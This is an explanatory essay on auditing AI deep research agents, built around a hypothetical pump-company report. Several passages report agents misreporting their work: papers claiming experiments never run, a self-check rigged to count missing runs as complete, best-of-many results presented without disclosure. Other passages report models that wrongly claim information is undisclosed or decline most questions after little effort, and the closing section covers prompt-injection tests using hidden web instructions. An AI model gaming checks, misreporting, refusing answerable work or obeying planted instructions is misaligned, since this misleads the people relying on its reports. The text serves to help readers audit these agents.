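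Three of the five citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 60%. The paragraph cites three of the four cases in which a source supports a statement, so citation thoroughness is 75%. Three of the six statements have no support in either source, so half are unsupported. A trustee would want to know that the sales figure is refuted while the electricity claim is only unsupported, but the tables have only yes and no, so they treat the two alike.

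DeepTRACE has two further measures for debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer is one-sided if it lacks either statements for the position or statements against it. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and a language model also gives its tone the top score for confidence, five out of five. These were the results for deep research products on 27 August 2025:

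| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

These figures are now out of date, and they were rough even at the time. The language model that judged support correlated moderately with human raters (0.62), and the one that judged confidence correlated at 0.72. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

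The measure of one-sidedness is crude as well. An answer counts as balanced if it has one sentence of criticism among twenty of praise, and as one-sided even if it correctly finds that all the evidence points one way. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people's reasons for disliking AI answers included both one-sided presentation and false balance, where an answer treats unequal evidence as equal. The overconfidence measure does not take into account whether the answer was right. Copilot gave one-sided answers almost every time but scored zero on overconfidence, apparently because its tone was mild.

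### Newer audits of citations

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Many readers do no more than click on a few links, which would give them a much better impression of the report than it deserves.

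As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up their sources when they have too many. The method may exaggerate the problem, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant to cover. Even so, claims in a report with a long list of sources still need to be checked against those sources.

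Some errors arise when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which some agents read pages, others take notes and a main agent assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of its mistakes were invented content, and the rest were citation faults, such as dropping a source. An uncited sentence may therefore still be true. Sentences that combine several documents deserve checking first.

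Other audits report different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The audits differ in their questions and in how strictly they define support, so a vendor's figure means little unless we know how it was measured. None of these newer audits repeats DeepTRACE's test of one-sidedness.

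A language model can do the first round of checking, but a person should review its verdicts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as checkers on a deliberately difficult set, in which the sources supported only 18.4% of the claims. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.750, which combines the share of approved citations that are sound with the share of sound citations that the checker approves. If both shares were equal, a quarter of the approved citations would be unsound. The differences between the eight models were small enough to be due to chance, so paying for the most expensive checker may not help much.

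### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A claim can pass the citation check and still overstate the evidence. Suppose one article reports that Norvik's pump saved electricity in a waterworks, and another reports that it saved none in a paper mill. A careful reader who opens only the first article will find support for the claim "The pump cuts electricity use" and accept it.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this fault "smoothing". To measure it, they extract a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and a second searches for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. Another model groups the evidence by topic, such as efficiency, and scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion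 is materially stronger than the evidence.

In October 2026 they applied this to seven systems and four sets of questions. The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more ranged from

- 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol
- 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5
- 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5
- 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

Two open-source systems fell between Claude and Gemini, with some overlap. These shares may be too high, because a person who independently scored a sample of 73 claims agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more, although their scores were usually within a point of the model's.

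One cause is that the agents opened few of the pages they cited, 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5. They mostly worked from search snippets, which rarely include the exceptions. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
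| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the fault in both models. The main conclusions often stayed the same but lost words such as "only" or gained a condition. Anyone who runs an agent can use this remedy with little effort. The trustee can collect the documents that the first report cites and ask for a second report based on their full text.

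### Why fluent text hides doubt

An unsure human expert may hesitate or write a clumsy paragraph full of exceptions, but a language model can write as smoothly about a figure it made up as about one it copied from a filing. In the Norvik report, the sentences about service income and electricity have the same plain style, although the first was based on the annual report and the second had no source.

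The form of the request matters too. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the agent was asked which of two methods was more promising, because it then had to justify a choice and tended to drop the qualifications. "Is Norvik a better investment than its rivals?" is the same kind of question.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments that people generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers, and that the models' usual explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal estimates of their accuracy were closer to the truth, which suggests that some of their uncertainty is missing from the answers people read. The models tested are now old, and readers may have become more wary since.

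### Measuring calibration

Calibration has a simple formal definition, which *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends from single predictions to long texts. Of all the claims that an agent makes with confidence $\beta$, a share $\beta$ should be right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = \beta) = \beta$$

This illustration uses assumed numbers. An agent has made 100 forecasts about companies, and enough time has passed to score them. Its instructions define what each wording means.

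| Wording | Stated confidence | Forecasts | Came true | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 points |
| "will probably" | 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points |
| "may" | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, is

$$0.4 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 12 \text{ points}$$

The table shows that the agent is overconfident when it writes "will". Predictions worded that way came true no more often than those with "will probably", so a reader who knew this record could take both to mean a 70% chance.

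Good calibration alone doesn't make an agent useful. This agent was right 66 times out of 100, so if it had attached "66%" to every forecast, its calibration would have been perfect, but nobody could have told the strong forecasts from the weak ones. A record also has to be fairly long, because with 40 forecasts and a success rate of 70%, chance alone can move the result by about 14 points in either direction.

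*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) points out that open-ended reports have no reference answers to score them against, and proposes estimating confidence while the agent works. *DualStake* (2026) also does this, asking the agent for its confidence after every search. It notes that such agents are usually overconfident without special training, so stating confidence as a percentage does not make it reliable.

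The trustee can still compare the wording with the labels from the earlier steps. "Will" is justified only if the claims are verified and there is no serious contrary evidence. By that standard, the evidence on Norvik supports only "could outgrow its market if it keeps its third large customer".

### Scoring an agent for admitting ignorance

DeepWeb-Bench, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues whose ethics appendix warns of misuse, is one of the few tests that reward an agent for saying it doesn't know. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent answers the same eight questions about eight companies or similar subjects. One question asks for a published figure, four require calculations from several figures, and two ask for a projection or for what would happen under some assumption. The eighth tests what the agent does when sources disagree or no good source exists.

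Every reference answer comes with its sources, graded at four levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| T1 | Company filings, official disclosures, final regulations |
| T2 | Research firms with published methods, official statistics |
| T3 | Reputable news media, brokers' research |
| T4 | Blogs, forums, unsigned commentary |

The levels show where a figure came from, not whether it is right. Norvik's annual report is T1, but it still presents the company the way Norvik wants it to be seen. Xie and colleagues admit that the scheme favours countries with strict disclosure rules. The scheme is still a quick way to sort a report's sources, and a central claim that rests only on T4 sources should worry any reader.

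An answer earns 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points. If a figure isn't public, "not available" with a reason earns 1, a wide range with an explained method earns 0.5, and any exact number earns 0. If the figure is public, the agent has to come close to it, usually within two percentage points when the figure is a percentage. A wrong number with the right direction can still earn 0.5. For example, the false claim that Norvik's sales grew 14% would earn 0.5 because sales did grow.

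Even with such partial credit, the nine models' average scores ranged from 16.79% (Kimi K2.6) to 33.37% (GPT-5.5). Because the scores include partial credit, GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily get a third of the answers right. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, which might have raised its own score, though its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 200 answers. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

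Two people then sorted 500 failed answers by cause:

| Cause | Four best models | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| An exact number without good evidence | 22% | 38% |
| Right inputs but a faulty calculation | 31% | 24% |
| One of two conflicting sources, with no mention of the other | 18% | 14% |
| An answer to a slightly different question | 15% | 12% |
| Failure to find a public source | 14% | 12% |

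Only 12% to 14% of the errors came from failing to find the source. Most arose after the agent had the evidence, so a reader who opened the link would often find that the source was correct but the agent's conclusion was wrong. The weaker models' main fault was false precision, while the stronger ones more often made calculation errors. In one case, MiniMax M2.7 found two respectable sources that disagreed about the change in average car prices at the Chinese manufacturer XPeng, and reported the higher figure as if it were the only one.

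For the trustee, this means redoing any calculation that matters and being suspicious of an exact figure when the company has no obvious reason to publish it.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Most tests encourage guessing because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the popular benchmarks and found that nearly all mark answers simply as right or wrong.

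In an investment, a wrong figure can cost more than a blank. Let a right answer be worth 1, a blank 0, and a wrong answer $-c$. An agent that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer earns, the agent should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Under right-or-wrong marking, wrong answers lose no points, so guessing can't lower the agent's score, however unsure it is. Only three leading models scored above zero on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that deducts points for wrong answers, when it was released.

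Abstention reduces errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and was wrong in 30% of cases, while Gemma declined less than 3% of the time and was wrong in 59%, about twice as often.

More capable models aren't reliably better at abstaining. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked models for short-term predictions that nobody can make dependably, including prices and sports results. Individual models committed to an answer in anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases, with no clear link to general ability. Adding one instruction was enough to bring the models' answers back into line with their own uncertainty.

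Too much caution has a price as well, and some of the newest models pay it. *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test with satellite images, included 41 questions that had an answer but required the agent to consult a map. Combining how often each model declined with how often its answers were right gives these shares of all attempts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.7% | 0.8% | 58.5% |
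| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.6% | 4.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28.4% | 4.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.6% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.1% | 22.0% | 8.9% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but it left more than half of the questions unanswered. By the rule above, it is a better choice than GPT-6 Sol only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably the case for a large investment but not for a first look at fifty companies. Terra is hard to justify however heavily wrong answers are weighed, because Astra gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

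Astra also did little careful research before declining to answer. On the wider set of questions that required recognising something in an image, it and the two GPT-6.1 models usually gave up after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image. Astra declined 25 of those questions on all three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. These rates may differ for company filings, but Codex showed the same fault in a financial memo when it falsely claimed that information was "not disclosed".

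"Not available" is also a claim to check, so the trustee should open the obvious document before accepting it. A report that leaves most answers blank is useless for a decision even if it contains no errors. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which abstains should tell the user where to find the answer. For Norvik, the agent could write "the annual report does not give the renewal terms, but the two customer contracts would", so that the trustee knows what to request. A bare "not available" could mean that the agent looked everywhere or that it never looked.

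## Keeping a source trail that others can audit

A source trail is a record that lets another person trace each claim to the passage behind it and see what the agent searched, read and left out. Much of the trustee's work on the Norvik report so far has been reconstructing information that whoever ran the agent could have saved. With a source trail, the trustee could find out in a minute whether the agent had searched for the customer contracts before writing "not available".

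### What to record

| Step | What to save | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact question and instructions, the model version, any limits on websites | Whether the request favoured one side |
| Search | Every query and the full list of results | Whether the agent looked for contrary evidence |
| Reading | Which results the agent opened, which it skipped, and why it rejected any it had read | Whether it passed over an important document |
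| Sources | A dated copy of each document, with a fingerprint | Whether the page has changed since |
| Claims | The sentence or table cell behind each claim, and the level of its source | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Contrary evidence | Passages that count against a conclusion, and the report's response to them | Whether the conclusion allows for them |
| Calculations | The inputs, the formula or code, and every version tried | Whether the result is right, and how many others there were |
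| Editing | The agent's draft and each later change, with the editor's name | Who added or removed a claim |
| Signature | The person who takes responsibility | Whom to question |

Source trails most often omit the search results that the agent saw but didn't use. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answers questions about American companies. In one run, the agent read a company's annual filing for 2024, although the filing for 2025 was in the same search results. An auditor who saw only a list of opened documents would find a genuine official filing and no sign that a newer one was available.

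Another question in that study asked how the profit margin of ASP Isotopes had changed between two dates in February, although the company reports by calendar year. The question looked faulty to the software that analysed the failures, to one of the models that reviewed them and, for a while, to the researchers. But the log showed that in one run the agent's own search had returned the answer, in the accounts of a company that ASP Isotopes had agreed to buy. In the next step the agent chose other figures. (A record of skipped documents is also necessary for the correction by selection probabilities, which needs the probabilities as well.)

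A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one digit in Norvik's annual report would give a different code, so a matching fingerprint shows that two people have the same document, though not that its contents are true. It also proves little if the author keeps both the copy and the fingerprint, because the author could replace both. If the author deposits the fingerprint with someone else on the day of the search, others can detect whether the copy was later replaced.

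Saving the agent's drafts lets auditors tell its mistakes from the editor's. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that generated 166 research papers. Its developers posted some of them after only a minimal integrity review, leaving the ideas, experiments and results as the system had produced them. By contrast, nobody outside Founder Securities knows how the wrong date got into its report on Chinese property, though a saved draft would probably show how it got there.

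A signature shows who is answerable for a report, but not whether that person understands it. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the chief editors of the machine learning journal TMLR, invited authors from ten papers to talk about their work. According to *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Shah met authors from seven of the papers. Authors from three couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Shah had picked papers that the journal was about to reject, so the share can't be generalized to other papers. But questioning people this way takes little effort, and the trustee could do the same with whoever signed the Norvik report.

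### Why a log of actions is not enough

PROV is the best-known standard for records of this kind. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, published it in 2013. It describes the history of a file or dataset with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as Norvik's annual report or a draft. An activity is something that happens over a period, such as a search session. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. Standard relations connect them, so a PROV record of the Norvik report might state that

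- the search session used the annual report
- the session generated the draft
- the draft derives from the annual report
- the research program carried out the session on behalf of a named analyst.

A shared vocabulary lets one company's software read another's records. But all four statements would be true even of the false claim that Norvik's sales grew 14%, because the log correctly records that the agent opened the annual report and then wrote the sentence.

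Rasheed and colleagues give a real example from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It had to make a neural network's training more energy-efficient without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, yet its paper still reported improved training efficiency. The logs showed what the system had run and what it had produced, but the evaluators spent hours working out how it had got from one to the other.

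One proposal is to label each link between a passage and a claim with a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and to give each supporting link a strength between 0 and 1. The agent would also store its reasoning at each step, but this is less reliable because the explanation is more text from the same model. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that such explanations need not reflect how the model reached its answer. The link to a passage is more useful to an auditor, who can read the passage and ignore the explanation.

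### Four measures of a trail

In February 2026 Rasheed and colleagues turned this idea into a proposed standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, with four measures. Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a complete path to a source}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Soundness concerns whether the links hold. It counts each pair of a claim and a source cited for it:

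$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the source supports the claim}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between the agent's sources that the report mentions. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim using the trail and the cited sources.

Suppose a report makes ten claims. Eight have a complete path to one source each, and six of those eight sources support their claims. The sources conflict on four points, and the report mentions one of these conflicts. An expert verifies five of the claims in 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 minutes.

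| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 8/10 | 80% |
| Soundness | 6/8 | 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | 1/4 | 25% |
| Audit effort | 15/5 | 3 minutes per claim |

Only six of the ten claims (60%) have support, and none of the measures gives this figure directly. It equals coverage times soundness here, but only because no claim cites more than one source. If the author adds four citations to one well-supported claim, all to copies of the same press release, ten of twelve claim-citation pairs hold and soundness rises to 83%, even though no other claim has gained support.

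The result also depends on a threshold. A model scores how strongly each source supports its claim, and the user of the standard decides what score is enough. If the eight scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, soundness is 75% with a threshold of 0.5 and 50% with a threshold of 0.75. Anyone who quotes the figure should give the threshold too.

For a report like the one on Norvik, the third measure is the weakest. It covers only conflicts among sources that the agent retrieved, so a tender notice it never found doesn't count. Nor does a fall in orders contradict a rise in service income, since both are true. If the promoter corrected the sales figure and deleted the electricity claim and the forecast, the paragraph could score perfectly on coverage and soundness, have no contradictions to declare and take a few minutes to verify. It would still leave out the two facts that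 matter most. An auditor checking for selective evidence also needs to see the list of skipped documents and search for themselves.

Rasheed and colleagues also say that an agent is auditable only if verifying its claims takes much less effort than producing them. This test is sensible when the alternative to using the agent is weeks of human research. Taken literally, it is nearly impossible to pass, because the agent writes the report in five minutes and checking the ten claims above would take half an hour.

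### What working systems have achieved

Rasheed and colleagues proposed the standard without measuring any system against it, and most systems don't save enough information for anyone to do so. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices), which are needed to reproduce a run.

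In *VeriTrace*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) built a deep research agent that keeps much of the information listed in the table above. Whenever it reads a page, it stores a word-for-word quotation, a short summary, the requirement that the finding addresses, the web address and the search task that led there. It also records contradictions. One part of the system then plans each section and links every point to two to five of these records, and another part writes the text from those records.

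Even so, many of VeriTrace's citations don't support the claims they're attached to. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, its citation accuracy was 68% with the model Qwen3.5-27B and 73% with DeepSeek V4. Two older commercial agents did slightly better, OpenAI's at 75% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 78%. VeriTrace ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping a trail makes citations worse. With DeepSeek, it produced the largest number of valid citations, about 236 per report. But, as with the medical answers in *Verifiable by Construction*, stored quotations didn't guarantee sound claims. Zhao and colleagues say the system can't fully prevent citations from drifting away from their sources.

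The finance agent is a better test of what an outsider can learn from a trail, because Galeone and colleagues neither built nor adjusted it, apart from replacing a paid search service. Their November 2026 study used full logs to examine 20 failed answers, and traced 13 failures to the agent's instructions, three to its tools and four to the model itself. To test the diagnosis, they gave the logs to four other language models, which named the same fault as the analysis software in 75 of 80 comparisons but located it within five steps of where the software did in only 45. A full log therefore seems good enough to establish what went wrong, but less reliable for finding the exact step.

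For one question about the casino company Caesars, the software's diagnosis was that changing a single decision would have fixed all the failed checks. But the log of another run showed that the agent had made the suggested decision and still failed all eight. An auditor with the trail of only one run would probably have accepted the diagnosis.

The study covered one agent and 27 questions, and it didn't test newer Claude models.

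### The 114 papers that failed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, is the largest test of whether agents' papers match their records. The researchers collected 15 unsolved problems from ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, 135 in all, and handed in their code and logs. The instructions stated every requirement, including that each number in the paper must match an entry in the logs.

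Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers from the other six agents passed, including those from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three Chinese models. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. Many papers had more than one fault. The study did not test the successors to these models.

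The standard was strict, since a single fault failed a paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who analysed the published files, the papers failed about a fifth of the individual checks. Typical faults were a claim of 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or of ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best results, was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain the ranking, but the number of failures depends on the judge.

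EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* presents the result as evidence that checking only the final manuscript has limits. The study did not compare reviewers who had the logs with reviewers who didn't, but the conclusion is hard to avoid for faults of this kind, because a false claim of 400 rounds of training looks exactly like a true one and a reviewer needs the logs to refute it.

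Even with the logs, searching the sources for a number is not enough to check it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers by hand. Of the 53 without proper support, 47 did appear in the agent's files, but as a different quantity. One agent reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) as an average, and another reported a time of 1.57 seconds as a ratio of 1.57. After allowing for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this type. Searching the files for the number would accept between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. In the same way, "30%" might appear in Norvik's annual report both as one customer's share of sales and as a tax rate.

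They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with its label in the files. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised almost all the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. However, the checker approves only about a quarter of all numbers, and 80 of the 126 it did not approve were also traceable. A "not verified" result is therefore a reason for a person to check the number, but a poor basis for accusing anyone.

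Agents are also unreliable auditors of their own trails. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 papers and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for missing results against the schedule instead of the plan, and the program counted 41 of 41 runs as complete. A promoter's trail could have the same flaw without any forgery if the agent that failed to look for some documents also supplied the list of documents to check.

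### How much to keep, and who may see it

A full log is safest to keep, because nobody knows in advance which skipped document will matter, but it is unwieldy. The files for 16 of the 135 papers were too large for the 10 gigabytes of storage that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had available, and those for another 15 exceeded the checker's time limit of 20 to 40 minutes. Those files contained experiments, and a report based on web pages would need much less space. People would still struggle to read the whole record, since one agent, Kimi K3, typically took more than 4,000 steps per paper.

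Links between claims and passages cost more human time. *Illustration, with assumed numbers.* An author needs two minutes to confirm the passage behind each claim, and a reader then needs one minute to check it instead of three. For a report with 50 claims, the author spends

$$50 \times 2 = 100 \text{ minutes}$$

and each reader saves

$$50 \times (3 - 1) = 100 \text{ minutes}$$

Linking every claim to its source is worth the effort if even one reader checks them all. Most readers won't, so for a routine memo it makes more sense to link only the ten claims on which the decision depends. The software should still save the full log, because doing so takes hardly any effort and nobody can recreate it later.

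Rasheed and colleagues expect automatic checks to take milliseconds per claim and to save more time than they take. That is plausible for checking whether a link exists. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is slower and less certain, as the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest.

Publishing a trail lets one careful reader check it for everyone else. But a pension fund's questions reveal what it is considering buying, and an official's searches may contain the names of private citizens. Saved copies of magazine articles and brokers' research may infringe copyright if the author puts them online. Published trails also show which pages agents rely on, which would help anyone selling planted sources.

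VeriTrace handles copyright by keeping only short excerpts with links and avoiding pages behind paywalls and logins. But short excerpts can leave out context that an auditor needs. For example, a quotation about Norvik's service income won't include the fall in orders on the next page.

Giving the trail only to a regulator avoids most of these problems. The regulator can require the complete record and keep it confidential. But it has limited staff, it usually looks only after someone complains, and everybody else has to trust its verdict. (Whether the law already requires anyone to keep such records is a separate question.)

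A compromise would suit most reports about companies. After removing personal details, the author publishes the question, the searches, the list of documents opened and skipped, and a short passage for each important claim. An auditor or lawyer bound to secrecy holds the full log and the saved copies. The author also publishes the fingerprints, so a reader who subscribes to the trade magazine can check that their copy of the article matches the one the agent read. For a confidential investment memo, the trustees would see the full record and nothing would be published.

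### One published run, 99 hidden ones

These checks don't show whether the author picked the published report from many runs. A promoter could run the agent 100 times, choose the report that flatters Norvik most, and publish it with its complete and genuine trail. An auditor would find that every search took place, every passage supports its claim, and the fingerprints match, but would not see the other 99 reports, most of which mention the tender. The trail can even make matters worse, because readers may trust a report more when it has one.

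Agents sometimes make many attempts and report only the best without being told to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe *InnovationEval*, a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when some of that selection was removed. In such a case, the full log of one session would expose the problem because it includes the discarded attempts, but a single log wouldn't be enough if the user had started each run in a separate session.

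Advance registration would require the author to file the question, the instructions, the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them before the first run. Galeone and colleagues show the value of setting a rule in advance. Their software rewrote the finance agent's instructions until the agent scored 14 percentage points higher on 18 practice questions. They had already written down how they would judge the new version on nine unseen questions. The gain on those was 1.5 points, well within the normal variation between runs. They write that without the rule they would have reported the 14-point gain, which would have been "true and worthless". Using the same rule, they confirmed a different change that cut the agent's costs by about two thirds.

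Galeone and colleagues wanted to know the answer, but a promoter could make the 100 runs in private and then register, as Norvik could with its old meter readings. Registration is more useful when the reader controls it. If the trustees write the question and tell Norvik's adviser to run it three times and hand over all three reports, the adviser has much less to choose from.

The company that provides the agent can more easily count hidden runs, because they all pass through its computers. OpenAI or Google could give a user a signed statement that the account ran, say, 100 reports about Norvik in the past month, with the date and fingerprint of each. The statement need not reveal the reports' contents. A reader could then ask for the other 99, or draw conclusions from a refusal. An honest author could also use the statement to prove that there was only one run.

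None of the studies above tested this, so how well it would work is a guess. A promoter could spread the runs over several accounts or companies, or use a downloaded model on a private computer, where no provider keeps a log. Somebody would have to decide whether a question about "Norvik" and one about "makers of industrial pumps" count as the same question. Providers would also have to keep records that many customers want them to delete. A large number of runs wouldn't prove bad faith either, because careful people also repeat their questions.

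Independent reruns need no cooperation from the provider. Suppose that an honest report reflects what the agent finds 80% of the time, while the promoter's favourite reflects what it finds 5% of the time. The trustee asks the published question five times. The chance that none of the five reports reaches the published conclusion is

$$0.2^5 = 0.0003 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^5 = 0.77$$

respectively. Five reports that all disagree with the published one would therefore be strong evidence of selection, provided that the runs are independent and the agent and the web haven't changed much in the meantime. The saved copies help with the last condition, because the trustee can see which documents are new.

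One rerun is far less informative, since honest results also vary. Galeone and colleagues ran the unchanged finance agent seven times on the same 18 questions, and it met between 105 and 123 of 149 requirements each time. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 requirements switched between met and unmet. But repetition is cheap, at less than $2 per question on average.

As with data analyses, rerunning the published question can't expose a promoter who tuned it beforehand, and the reruns will also draw on any planted sources. The trustee should therefore also run a neutral version of the question. If the published wording reliably gives a flattering report and the neutral wording reliably finds the tender, the selection came from the published wording, which the trail records in its first line.

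## Restricting who may use agents and their reports, and for what

A source trail helps only if somebody can make the author keep one, and a promoter has good reason to refuse. Rules could require a trail or try to stop promoters from using the agent. Four kinds of restriction already apply to deep research agents and their reports, and they differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Restriction | Who can enforce it | What a violator risks | Who escapes most easily |
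|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-only terms | The people who released the benchmark or tool | A complaint, or in theory a lawsuit | Anyone who has downloaded it |
| An AI provider's usage policy | The company that runs the model | Loss of the account | Users of downloadable models |
| An organisation's own rule | The employer | Discipline or dismissal | Everyone outside the organisation |
| Law | Regulators, courts and sometimes injured investors | Fines, damages or prison | Publishers whom nobody can identify |

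### Terms that allow evaluation only

Xie and colleagues say that their benchmark, DeepWeb-Bench, is "intended solely for evaluating deep research agents" and that users should not train models on its reference answers or rely on them for "actual investment or business decisions". Peng and colleagues set similar terms for Herculean, their benchmark of financial tasks, and disclaim responsibility for any losses.

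Honest users have good reasons to comply with the data's terms. The reference answers go out of date, and a bank's lawyers will read the terms before anyone uses the data. A promoter loses nothing by complying, because promoters want an agent that writes reports, and a table of old answers about other companies can't do that.

The terms also permit the one use that might help a misuser: testing an agent to find and fix its faults. If a developer learns from the benchmark that an agent calculates badly and corrects it, that counts as evaluation, and the promoter can then use the better agent like anyone else. Peng and colleagues warn that people could use stronger agents to generate misleading market commentary. Their main remedy is to publish the benchmark and code so that others can examine what the agents do and where they fail. That may be more useful than the restriction on use, which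 nobody is likely to enforce.

### What OpenAI tested before release

A provider can do more than benchmark developers can, because it trains the model and can refuse to release it. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran on its first deep research agent, which used an early version of the o3 model.

One of several tests relevant to misleading reports used web pages with hidden instructions, such as to recommend a particular website. Before OpenAI added protections, five such attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of text-only trials and 5% to 19% of trials with images. Afterwards, no attack succeeded in more than 0.5% of text-only trials or 2.6% of trials with images. This is a good result, but a planted source can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. The test would not have covered the false summary in *DRNoise*, which stated a wrong answer in an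 ordinary tone.

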